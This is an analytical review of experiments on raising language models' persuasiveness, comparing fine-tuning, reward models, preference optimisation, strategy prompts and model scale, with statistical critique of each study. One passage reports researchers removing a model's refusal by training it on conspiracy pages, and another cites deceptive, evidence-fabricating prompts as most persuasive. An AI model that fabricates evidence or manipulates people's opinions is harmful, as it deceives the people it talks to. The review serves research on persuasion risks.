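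By the same arithmetic, the selection only slightly favours even a technique known to work. In study 1, one conversation in eight used the information prompt, which did about 2 pp better than the average prompt. With a total spread of 16 pp, that advantage raises the prompt's share of the selected quarter from 12.5% to only about 14.5%, so the training set would contain barely more fact-heavy dialogues than a random sample.

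The top quarter of conversations probably includes too many people who are easily persuaded. Age, party and starting opinion don't capture how easily someone is persuaded, so these people end up in the top quarter whatever the chatbot wrote. Training on their conversations gives a model few examples of arguing with someone who resists.

The reward model was trained on data from the same study and did far better than fine-tuning, probably because it also learned from the conversations that failed to persuade. A model that predicts outcomes across tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of the luck in each one, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every selected conversation as if its arguments had caused the whole change. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try selecting the training dialogues by the reward model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, which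 seems the natural way to combine the two methods.

### Essays and preference pairs

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested written arguments instead of conversations. They randomly assigned 835 US adults to five groups. Everyone rated ten statements, for example that the country should expand the Supreme Court or that it should keep the penny in circulation. For each one, they read a supporting text for at least 45 seconds and then rated the statement again.

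An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which another developer had already altered to refuse fewer requests, wrote the texts for three of the groups. It still refused to make a text more persuasive, so the researchers first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it comply. (Hackenburg and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing refusals from the ordinary dialogues on which they trained their Llama models.) One group read texts that the model wrote after the conspiracy-theory training.

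Another group read texts from the same model after supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments from a public dataset by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Persuasion Index* (2026), a study of how to analyse persuasive text, the dataset holds 3,882 arguments by people and language models, with readers' agreement before and after reading them. Dalmiere and colleagues don't describe removing unsuccessful arguments at this stage, so the model seems to have imitated those as well as the successful ones. A further group read texts from the model after a final round of preference optimisation, which used the readers' ratings.

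The remaining participants read either texts by GPT-4 or a "neutral" text, a single sentence stating the position, such as that the penny should stay in circulation. All the model-written texts drew on the reader's personal profile. The changes below are averages over the ten statements, in points on a continuous agreement scale. They cannot be converted to percentage points because the article does not give the scale's length.

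| Text | Participants | Average change | Change beyond the neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 | – |
| Llama trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| The same, plus persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Persuasive fine-tuning raised the conspiracy-trained model's score by 0.076 points, a 73% relative increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .006). Dalmiere and colleagues report the effect size as d = 0.30, meaning that the difference between the two averages was 0.30 times the standard deviation of individual scores.

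It is less clear what the increase means, because the comparison model is not one that people would use for persuasion. The researchers did not test the Llama before its conspiracy training. That training taught it to continue a web page's title with the first 1,800 characters of a conspiracy text, which may well have made it worse at arguing for statehood for Puerto Rico. The persuasive fine-tuning might then have restored the lost ability without making the model more persuasive than the original Llama.

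The researchers also changed the model's instructions between training stages. In the conspiracy stage, they told it to give its opinion and to be helpful, truthful and honest. In the persuasive stage, they told it to reply with a more persuasive version of the user's text. If they kept these instructions when they generated the texts for participants, part of the gain came from the prompt.

### What preference optimisation added

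Dalmiere and colleagues used a variant called identity preference optimisation. For each claim, they took two arguments from the Anthropic dataset whose readers had moved by clearly different amounts, and labelled the one with the larger change the winner (w) and the other the loser (l). Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ( log[π(w) ÷ π₀(w)] − log[π(l) ÷ π₀(l)] − 1 ÷ 2τ )².

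Here π(w) is the probability the model now gives the winning argument, and π₀(w) is the probability it gave before this stage. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the winner's probability, and the second measures the same for the loser. Their difference is how far the model has shifted towards the winner. The last term is the target for that shift, which the developer sets through τ. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, and the loss is zero when the odds of the winner over the loser are e (about 2.7) times what they were before this stage.

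The formula squares the distance from the target, so overshooting raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. In direct preference optimisation, the more common method, the loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. A fixed target is safer when some winners won by luck, because it limits how far one lucky pair can shift the model.

The final model moved readers 0.007 points more than the fine-tuned one (d = 0.03, p = .81). This is not strong evidence that preference optimisation is useless, because with about 175 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of around d = 0.30 or more. The 95% interval implied by the group averages runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 points, and its upper end is more than three-quarters of the gain from persuasive fine-tuning. Dalmiere and colleagues write that they cannot conclude the two models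 are equally persuasive.

They suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the dataset during fine-tuning, since both stages used the same arguments. The preference stage also adjusted the model in steps at least ten times smaller than in fine-tuning, so the two models may have written very similar texts.

The pairs themselves are probably the larger problem. Dalmiere and colleagues scored each argument by a single reader's final rating minus the initial one, and required the two scores in a pair to differ by more than two scale points. *Persuasion Index* shows how much such a score depends on the reader. In its data, 97% of participants who began at the strongest level of agreement stayed there after reading, as did 74.4% of those who began at the strongest level of disagreement. An excellent argument read by someone who already fully agreed would score zero and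 could enter the training data as the less persuasive of its pair. *Persuasion Index* removed such participants before using the data, but Dalmiere and colleagues describe no such step.

The spreads assumed earlier for the UK conversations give a rough estimate of how often the labels would be right. Suppose the total standard deviation is 16 pp, the true one is 3 pp, and one text beats another by 40 pp, each with a single listener. The expected true difference is then 3.5% of 40 pp, or 1.4 pp, and the apparent winner is really the better text only about 63% of the time. Training on such pairs may still work, but it takes a great many of them to outweigh the labeling errors.

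### GPT-4 and the role of starting attitude

GPT-4 persuaded readers no better than one bare sentence, which is hard to reconcile with other research. In study 1 of the UK experiments, a 200-word message from the later GPT-4o moved people by about 6 percentage points relative to a control group. Dalmiere and colleagues note that a general-purpose model may need personal data or a carefully written prompt, but they report that GPT-4 had personal data and a persuasive prompt in their experiment. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote balanced texts while the others took sides. Whatever the reason, the result is a poor basis for claiming that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-4 in general.

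The effect of training also depended on readers' initial agreement (p < .001). The estimated advantage of persuasive fine-tuning over the conspiracy-trained model was largest among readers who started with low agreement (0.146 points) and almost zero among those who started with high agreement (0.019 points). This could be because readers who already agreed had little room to move up the scale.

The other figures in this part of the analysis cannot all be right. At the middle starting attitude, the article puts the preference-optimised model 0.121 points below the fine-tuned one, although the group averages put it 0.007 above. It also puts GPT-4 0.127 points above the neutral text, although the averages show no difference. Swapping the labels of GPT-4 and the preference-optimised model makes both numbers agree with the averages, so someone probably mixed them up. It is still unclear which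 of those two models' effects depended more on the starting attitude. The researchers did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight, but they say they fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

The size of the shift also varied by topic. Across all groups, readers' views moved by 0.225 points on statehood for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and by 0.017 points on whether social media makes people stupid. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people hold firmer views on matters they know from daily life. If so, the same training might have produced a noticeably different gain on another ten topics.

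### Learning from likes

Social media can make up for the shortage of listeners, because thousands of people can react to one post. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) used this idea in one of the earlier attempts to make a small model more persuasive than a large one. They gathered 180 million tweets from company accounts and kept 13.2 million after removing replies, tweets from before 2015, very short tweets and tweets with fewer than four likes. From these they built 1.57 million pairs of tweets with similar content, posted by the same account within 45 days of each other, in which one tweet received clearly more likes.

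Pairing similar tweets from the same account rules out some obvious explanations for a difference in likes, such as one brand being more famous than the other, or one tweet announcing a product launch while the other is a routine notice. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the time separating two tweets and the difference in their likes.

They then trained Vicuna-1.5, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on three kinds of task: predicting how many likes a tweet would get, writing a tweet for a given number of likes, and rewriting the weaker tweet of a pair into the stronger one. One version was also trained on explanations the model had generated of why one tweet did better. The trained model picked the more popular tweet of a pair about 77% of the time when the tweets came from accounts or periods outside its training data. GPT-4o, given ten examples,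 was right about 60% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Singh and colleagues used a tournament with chess-style ratings to compare how well models rewrote tweets. The trained model averaged about 1,300 points, GPT-4o 1,251, GPT-4 1,213 and the original Vicuna 877. The trained model's lead of about 90 points over GPT-4 means it would win roughly 63% of the time, and its lead over the original Vicuna means it would win about 92%.

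Another 13-billion-parameter model, rather than human readers, judged that tournament. The researchers had trained it by the same method on the complete tweet data, including the test set. This gave the fine-tuned model an advantage, because it and the judge had learned the same patterns from this dataset. The judge was also wrong about nearly one in five real pairs. The large improvement over the original Vicuna is probably real in the sense that the new tweets look more like popular company tweets, but the narrow lead over GPT-4 and GPT-4o could easily come from the choice of judge.

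Likes measure engagement, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Someone who likes a post about a new phone may have wanted the phone for months. Likes also depend on how many people the platform showed the tweet to, and two tweets from one account a month apart may have had very different audiences. Still, the data have little of the single-listener noise that hampered the other two studies. Singh and colleagues also report that the skill carries over to the Anthropic opinion data, but in that test the model predicted readers' reactions to existing arguments and did not write its own.

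Comments that changed someone's mind may still be less persuasive than what a current model already writes, which would make them poor training data. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes it. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared award-winning comments with counter-arguments by GPT-3.5. By majority vote, they picked GPT-3.5's text as more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. The crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, which is weaker evidence than an award. But if their guesses are even roughly right, fine-tuning on the human comments could make a current model less persuasive.

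Research on charity appeals is older and has its own collection of 1,017 dialogues between people about donating. Developers have used these dialogues since 2019 to build small chatbots that ask for donations. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) still tests new systems on them, and human judges compare how persuasive the systems are.

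### Why the two human experiments disagree

Fine-tuning clearly helped in the American experiment but barely helped in the UK ones, largely because the starting models differed. Before fine-tuning, the UK experiments' Llama models already argued for the assigned position and shifted people's views by about 7 percentage points. In the American experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had recently been trained to write conspiracy pages.

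Fine-tuning may increase a model's inclination to argue more than its skill at arguing. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on harmless persuasive text and then gave it topics without asking it to persuade. Its rate of persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy topics and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion. The fine-tuned model often took a definite side. The study counted attempts and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, but a model that takes a side will usually move readers further than one that hedges. A chatbot instructed to persuade, like those in the UK, is already trying to do so and has little to gain from a stronger inclination to argue.

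The experiments also agree more than their headline results suggest. The UK fine-tuning and the American preference optimisation both trained a chatbot to favour texts that had changed someone's mind, judging each text by one person's measured change of opinion, and both added very little. The clear gain came from imitating arguments regardless of whether they had worked. The UK reward model also learned from measured changes of opinion, but it chose replies rather than writing them.

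Part of the gap between the two studies' effect sizes comes from how they were calculated. The UK effect of 0.26 percentage points, against a spread between individuals of about 15 points, gives d = 0.02, compared with 0.30 in the American study. But Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's answers over ten topics, which reduces the spread between individuals and so raises d. If the answers were independent, a d of 0.30 on the average would correspond to about 0.09 on a single topic, which is still larger than the UK result, but by much less than a factor of fifteen.

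A decisive experiment would start from one competent open-weight model and compare four versions of it under the same instructions:

- the model without persuasive fine-tuning;
- the model fine-tuned on a random sample of persuasive texts;
- the model fine-tuned on the same number of texts, chosen by their measured effect on many readers;
- the model after preference optimisation on pairs chosen from the same measurements.

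Comparing the original model with the one trained on random texts would measure the effect of imitating persuasive writing. The further effect of choosing texts that had worked would be the difference between the models trained on random and chosen texts. Neither experiment isolated this second effect.

The noisy-selection calculation also gives an estimate of how large such an experiment would have to be. If researchers chose each text by one reader's reaction, the expected advantage over random texts would be 0.7 pp, and they would need about 7,200 participants per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. If they instead had 20 people rate each of 1,000 texts, they would need 20,000 ratings, fewer than the responses in study 2. The top quarter would then truly be about 2.5 pp better than random texts, and if the model fully reproduced that advantage, fewer than 600 participants per version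 would be enough. Those 250 texts would be a small training set, so the researchers might need to test more texts or have the model write variations on the best ones.

Half of the participants in each group should also talk to a version with the information prompt. The UK experiments could not show whether fine-tuning adds anything to a good prompt, because their fine-tuned models never received one.

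## Which persuasion strategies work when a model is told to use them

Strategy prompts require far fewer resources than training, because an operator writes a paragraph of instructions once and needs neither training data nor a second model. In the UK experiments, the best strategy prompt made chatbots 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, about the same as the gain from using the reward model with the Llama models. The worst made them 1.53 percentage points less persuasive than the plain instruction.

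### The eight prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues began every prompt with the same lines, including an order to say hello "and then start persuading". Every prompt except the plain instruction then gave the model the role of a canvasser, someone who talks to voters on behalf of a campaign, and described how that canvasser works.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Idea about human persuasion behind it |
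|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with the strongest facts, studies and expert opinions, especially ones the listener is unlikely to know | New, relevant information moves most people, whatever their party |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument, such as costs, fairness and comparisons with other countries, and rebut every objection | Speakers in the UK Parliament build their cases from a recognisable set of rhetorical elements |
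| Mix | Choose among the other six strategies and switch between them freely | None of its own |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people already agree and that support is growing | People tend to follow what others like them do and approve of |
| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about a particular person, then connect it to the issue | Listeners absorbed in a story argue back less |
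| Moral reframing | Find out which moral values the listener holds, then present the position as serving them | People accept arguments built on their own values more readily than arguments built on someone else's |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and argue only after understanding the listener's view | People who feel heard and not judged are readier to think again |
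| Plain instruction | Be as persuasive as possible | None |

The comparison bears on an old disagreement about how much facts change political opinions. Some researchers doubt that facts have much effect, because people defend their group's views. On that theory, a persuader should appeal to values or identity, or use stories, instead. Others think that exposure to facts and evidence is one of the main ways people change their minds, even when the facts are unwelcome.

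### The information prompt came first

The table gives each prompt's effect in percentage points, compared with the plain instruction. Study 1 has a column for each of its two conversations. The second conversation was always with GPT-4o.

| Prompt | Study 1, first | Study 1, second | Study 2 | Study 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 | +2.29 |
| Mix | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 | +1.37 |
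| Debate | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 | +1.26 |
| Social norms | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 |

The pooled estimates have standard errors of about 0.23 percentage points, so social norms and storytelling were indistinguishable from the plain instruction, while the other five differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

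The 27% in the *Science* abstract is the information prompt's relative gain, from 8.34 pp with the plain instruction to 10.60 pp. That difference of 2.26 pp is slightly smaller than the 2.29 pp in the table, which compares the two groups of listeners directly, without using the control group. The model behind the 8.34 pp figure had already been told to persuade, so the 27% is the gain from also telling it how.

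Even the prompts at the bottom of the table changed opinions. If the plain instruction shifted opinions by 8.34 pp, deep canvassing shifted them by about 6.8 pp and moral reframing by about 7.6 pp. A campaign using either strategy would have been more persuasive if it had left the strategy description out of the prompt.

The mix did 0.92 pp worse than information alone. This is a little surprising, because the mix prompt contained almost the whole text of the information prompt and left the model free to use only that strategy. The result suggests that models are not especially good at judging which strategy will work best.

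Debate led in the first conversation of study 1, but its lead of 0.56 pp over information is only slightly larger than the standard error of that difference. In the second conversation, information led debate by 1.54 pp, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Changes in the models or the issues between the two conversations could explain the reversal. Many of the 13 models in the first conversation were small, and small models have fewer facts to offer when an operator asks for them.

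In study 3, the information prompt's gain over the average of the other seven prompts varied a lot among the stronger models.

| Model | Other prompts (pp) | Information prompt (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.52 | 10.37 | +1.85 |
| Grok-3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | +2.81 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.84 | 15.37 | +3.53 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | +5.02 |

GPT-4.5 gained 3.15 percentage points more than the older GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 4.94). The article reports that the March 2025 GPT-4o also gained more than the older version, but the supplement's main estimate of that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056).

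Deep canvassing went the other way, falling to 3.47 pp below the plain instruction in study 3. Calculated from the published averages, the effect of deep canvassing was a little over 7 pp in both study 2 and study 3, while the effect of the plain instruction rose from about 8 pp to almost 11. The deep canvassing script seems to have kept stronger models from being more persuasive than weaker ones.

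### Whether the strategies failed or the chatbots did

A strategy could do badly in such an experiment because it doesn't persuade people or because the chatbot carried it out poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models at least followed their instructions. They gave GPT-4o the text of every strategy and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how present each one was in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. Under each prompt, the strategy the model was told to use received the highest average score.

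This shows that the models didn't ignore the prompts, but not that they used the strategies well, because a grader looking for open questions will find them whether or not the listener felt understood. The researchers also warn that no people checked these scores and that having one AI evaluate another is somewhat circular.

The order of a strategy's steps may matter as much as the theory behind it. The information and debate prompts instruct the model to lead with its best evidence or argument. Deep canvassing and moral reframing instruct it to explore the listener's views first, and only these two strategies did clearly worse than the plain instruction. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so three turns of listening took up almost half of a typical conversation. The shared opening lines also work against deep canvassing, because they instruct the model to start persuading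 right after the greeting. And all participants had just explained their views in a text box, so some of the reflection that deep canvassing is meant to produce had already happened in every group, including the control group.

The storytelling and social norms prompts also had problems. The storytelling prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. A chatbot has to invent that person, and the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. The social norms prompt called for examples of local support and endorsements from respected figures, which may be hard to find for an unpopular policy.

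Deep canvassing has a much better record when people do it. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reviews that evidence. In a field experiment David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016, brief doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Later studies of canvassers who listened without judging found reliable changes of opinion on immigration. For moral reframing, the review cites messages in favour of abortion rights that gained support when they appealed to the reader's own moral values.

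The UK results don't contradict this record, because the experiments tested something narrower. Human deep canvassing combines listening with personal stories, and the UK experiments split these into two prompts. Canvassers were also trying to change how people felt about a group, which is a different task from raising support for a housing policy. Deep canvassing is valued mainly because its effects last, but the UK ranking is based on ratings made minutes after the conversation, and the one-month follow-up gives results for GPT-4o as a whole, not for each prompt. A strategy with a smaller initial effect could be ahead after three months if its effect faded more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their evidence doesn't show these strategies to be less effective in general, and that people may perceive an AI as less empathic than a person.

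Crabtree and colleagues tried the approach with a chatbot. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,877 US adults either to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and the chatbot argued for transgender rights in terms of the values each person rated highest. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but the gains were much smaller a week later.

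This shows that a chatbot using moral arguments can change attitudes, as the moral reframing prompt did in the UK. But no group had an ordinary persuasive conversation, so we can't tell whether the moral arguments themselves helped. Attitudes changed more in conversations that matched a person's values more closely, which suggests the moral arguments may have helped, but the researchers did not assign that match at random. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (12.2%) than the control group (1.5%), though the results held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

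Chatbots can be good persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly paired participants with an AI or a human for a text conversation about one of ten UK policies. The human persuaders included laypeople who had won their places in a tournament and coached elite debaters. They could earn large cash bonuses for being persuasive, but the AI still did better. To tell whether a strategy is weak or chatbots carry it out badly, researchers would have to give people and chatbots the same eight prompts in the same chat window. If human deep canvassers also did badly there, the cause would be the medium or the short time rather than the chatbot.

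### Other experiments that assigned a strategy

The idea that listening should beat arguing has had another direct test. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own view, in one of four ways:

- a single general message;
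- a single message tailored to the participant;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview".

In motivational interviewing, a technique from therapy, the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change instead of offering new arguments, so they don't feel the urge to argue back. Argyle and colleagues predicted that this strategy would work best and that the general message would work worst.

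They found no such order. The approaches generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, with no clear differences among the general message, the tailored message and direct argument. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration views. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so smaller advantages may have gone unnoticed.

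This matches the UK ranking, where the chatbot that mostly asked questions also did worst, even though the countries and models were different. But the motivational interview was gentler than direct argument and also contained no new information. The missing information alone could account for the result.

Telling a model to adopt a group identity doesn't seem to help much either. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) tested GPT-4's messages on polarised issues with 4,955 participants. Telling the model to write as a partisan offered limited advantage, although its messages rivalled those of human experts and did better on some issues. This fits the weak results of the social norms prompt, which also relied on making people feel that others like them already agree.

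In an earlier comparison, from 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for single written arguments under four instructions: make a compelling case, write like an expert in rhetoric, reason logically, or deceive. The deceptive instruction, which allowed the model to make up evidence, produced the most persuasive arguments. But in the UK experiments, a prompt to fabricate was not clearly more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt.

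Research on conspiracy theories gives some support to the top of the UK ranking. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That experiment tested only one approach, but *Just the facts* varied key features of such conversations across eight groups totaling 1,297 people, and the effect remained after most of the changes. With about 160 people per group, though, only large differences between groups would have shown up.

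Persuasion could also depend on whether people think the evidence comes from a machine, which they might trust more or less than a person. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, found that the conversations also worked when people thought the AI was a human. This suggests that strategies based on facts don't depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI, but it is weak evidence about deep canvassing, where a human listener may be part of what persuades. Evidence also bears more directly on a conspiracy theory, which is a claim about what happened, than on a question such as how high taxes should be.

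### When the information prompt stopped helping

The most serious challenge to the UK ranking comes from tests of newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the exact information prompt from the UK experiments with a plain request to persuade. They ran one experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 participants and another in November 2025 with 6,157. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. They took one fixed side of each issue in the first experiment and always opposed the participant's view in the second.

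When results were pooled across models, the information prompt had no clear advantage on either issue in either experiment. The results by model below are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they cannot be compared directly with the UK averages.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
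| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the GPT result. In August, each estimate had a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the small gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok could easily be chance, but GPT-4.1's loss probably is not. The November estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 points, but GPT-5 also shows a loss, larger than GPT-4.1's.

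This is hard to reconcile with the UK results, where OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gained more from the prompt than any other model in study 3. The choice of issues may partly explain the difference. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years and may have heard most of the relevant facts, whereas the UK experiments covered 707 positions, many of which were probably less familiar to participants. But the issues can't explain why the prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive and didn't do the same to the three other models in the same experiment.

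To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies on a scale from 1 to 5. The information prompt led models to cite more sources and numbers and to appeal less to moral values. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. Each extra rating point for urging action was associated with a 0.38-point larger change on the five-point opinion scale, while an extra point for citing sources and numbers was associated with almost no difference (0.007 points).

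These figures are not evidence that calls to action persuade people. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree, and to keep rebutting someone who isn't, so the listener's reaction may have shaped the chatbot's strategy. The researchers make the same point and call the analysis exploratory.

Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a model became less persuasive when they forbade it to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. The two papers' findings could also both be true, because a model may need facts to persuade anyone and still gain nothing from being told to use more of them.

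Newer models may already be close to that point. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five models that had not been told to persuade. The models did so anyway in virtually every conversation, mostly with logic and numbers, while people on Reddit discussing the same topics relied more on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. Telling a model to argue from evidence changes less if it already does so, and it can displace a more effective approach. Among the models in its experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

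Chen and colleagues tested models available in 2025, so an operator using a newer model would have to test the prompts again. If opinions varied as much as they did in the UK experiments, the operator would need roughly 900 listeners per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two prompts.

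## How the gains compare with those from larger models and personal data

According to the *Science* abstract, the persuasive power of current and near-future AI probably comes more from post-training and prompting than from larger models or personal data. In the University of Oxford press release, this became the heading "Fine-tuning and prompting matter more than scale". The heading is true for some comparisons in the data and false for others, partly because a difference in "scale" can mean twice the effective compute or five thousand times as much.

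### What ten times the compute adds

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of scale from 17 models without persuasion post-training. They fitted a straight line to the models' persuasive effects against the base-10 logarithm of effective compute. This assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the effect.

| Models | Gain per tenfold compute (pp) | 95% interval |
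|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven company-tuned models | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best measure of scale itself, because its ten Qwen and Llama models differ mainly in their initial training. A curve predicted their results somewhat better than the straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. The gain from a tenfold increase may therefore differ between small and large models.

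Comparing the company-tuned models can't isolate the effect of scale, because each company adds its own undisclosed post-training. A larger model may have had worse tuning than a smaller one. The compute figures are also rough. The article puts GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a table in its supplement gives four times as many. The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on industry insiders' remarks that it took ten times the compute of GPT-4. Random errors in compute estimates make a fitted line flatter than the true relationship.

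The interval for the company-tuned models barely includes 1.83 pp, so their low estimate doesn't show that scale stops mattering for the strongest models. In a direct test, their slope was 1.39 pp lower than that of the open models (interval 0.11 to 2.72), but differences in tuning could explain this gap just as well as a limit on the effect of scale.

### The reward model and the prompt, measured in compute

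In study 2, adding a reward model to Llama-3.1-8B increased its persuasiveness more than switching to Llama-3.1-405B, which took about 50 times as much compute. The reward model added 3.04 pp to the small model, while the large model without it was 1.71 pp more persuasive than the small one (7.64 pp against 5.93 pp). The small model with the reward model therefore beat the large model without it by 1.33 pp, and the published standard errors imply an interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.2 pp.

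Study 1 gives the opposite answer. The same two models were 3.46 pp apart there (8.70 against 5.24), which is more than the reward model's gain. The line fitted to the ten open models makes it almost a tie. A 50-fold increase is 1.70 tenfold steps, so the line predicts

1.70 × 1.83 = 3.1 pp.

The gap between the two Llamas was twice as large in study 1 as in study 2, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Study 2 covered far more positions, so the larger model's advantage may depend on the issue. The researchers' scaling analysis puts the study 2 gap at 2.18 pp, but judging by its sample size, it seems to include about 2,700 extra people who talked to a large Llama given the information prompt or told to fabricate. The 1.71 pp figure comes from a more even comparison.

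The same arithmetic converts any gain into the increase in compute that would match it:

equivalent increase = 10^(gain ÷ gain per tenfold compute).

At a slope of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, matching the information prompt's gain of 2.29 pp would take about 18 times the compute (2.29 / 1.83 = 1.25, and 10^1.25 ≈ 18). This estimate is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope is in the exponent.

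| Estimate of scale | Gain per tenfold (pp) | Compute to match the reward model on the small Llama | Compute to match the information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llamas, study 1 | 2.03 | 31 times | 13 times |
| Ten open models | 1.83 | 46 times | 18 times |
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 82 times | 28 times |
| Two Llamas, study 2 | 1.00 | about 1,100 times | about 190 times |

Even on the estimate most favourable to scale, a paragraph of instructions did as much as a 13-fold increase in compute. That makes prompting a remarkably cheap method, at least for the models in the UK experiments. (The information prompt gave no overall advantage in the later tests by Chen and colleagues.)

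Over the full range of open models, though, scale increased persuasion more than any single method did. Qwen1.5-0.5B moved people's views by 1.24 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-405B, which used 5,000 times the compute, moved them by 8.70. The difference of 7.46 points is more than three times the information prompt's gain and more than twice the reward model's largest gain.

The abstract's claim is about the near future, where the case against scale is stronger. The line fitted to all 17 models predicts a gain of 1.59 pp from a model with ten times the compute of the best models of early 2025, and 3.19 pp from one with a hundred times. But persuasion post-training has also added little to company-tuned models like these. The reward model's average gain on them was only 0.63 pp, less than the gain predicted from a tenfold increase in compute.

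### What general post-training can do

The largest gain that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to post-training came from a change OpenAI made to GPT-4o. In study 3, the March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version (interval 2.91 to 4.09). That difference exceeds the 3.19 pp predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers assume that the two versions have the same scale.

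That comparison slightly favours post-training because the 3.50 pp includes conversations in which a reward model selected the replies, whereas the scaling line uses only models without one. Without the reward model, the two versions were 3.15 pp apart (2.32 to 3.99), so the update had about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in scale, not a larger one.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what caused the difference. The company may have changed only the post-training, as the researchers assume, or it may also have continued the initial training on newer text. It's also unclear whether OpenAI wanted a more persuasive model or got one as a side effect of making it more helpful or talkative. The result shows that two versions of one product can differ greatly in persuasiveness, but it doesn't provide a method for reproducing the difference.

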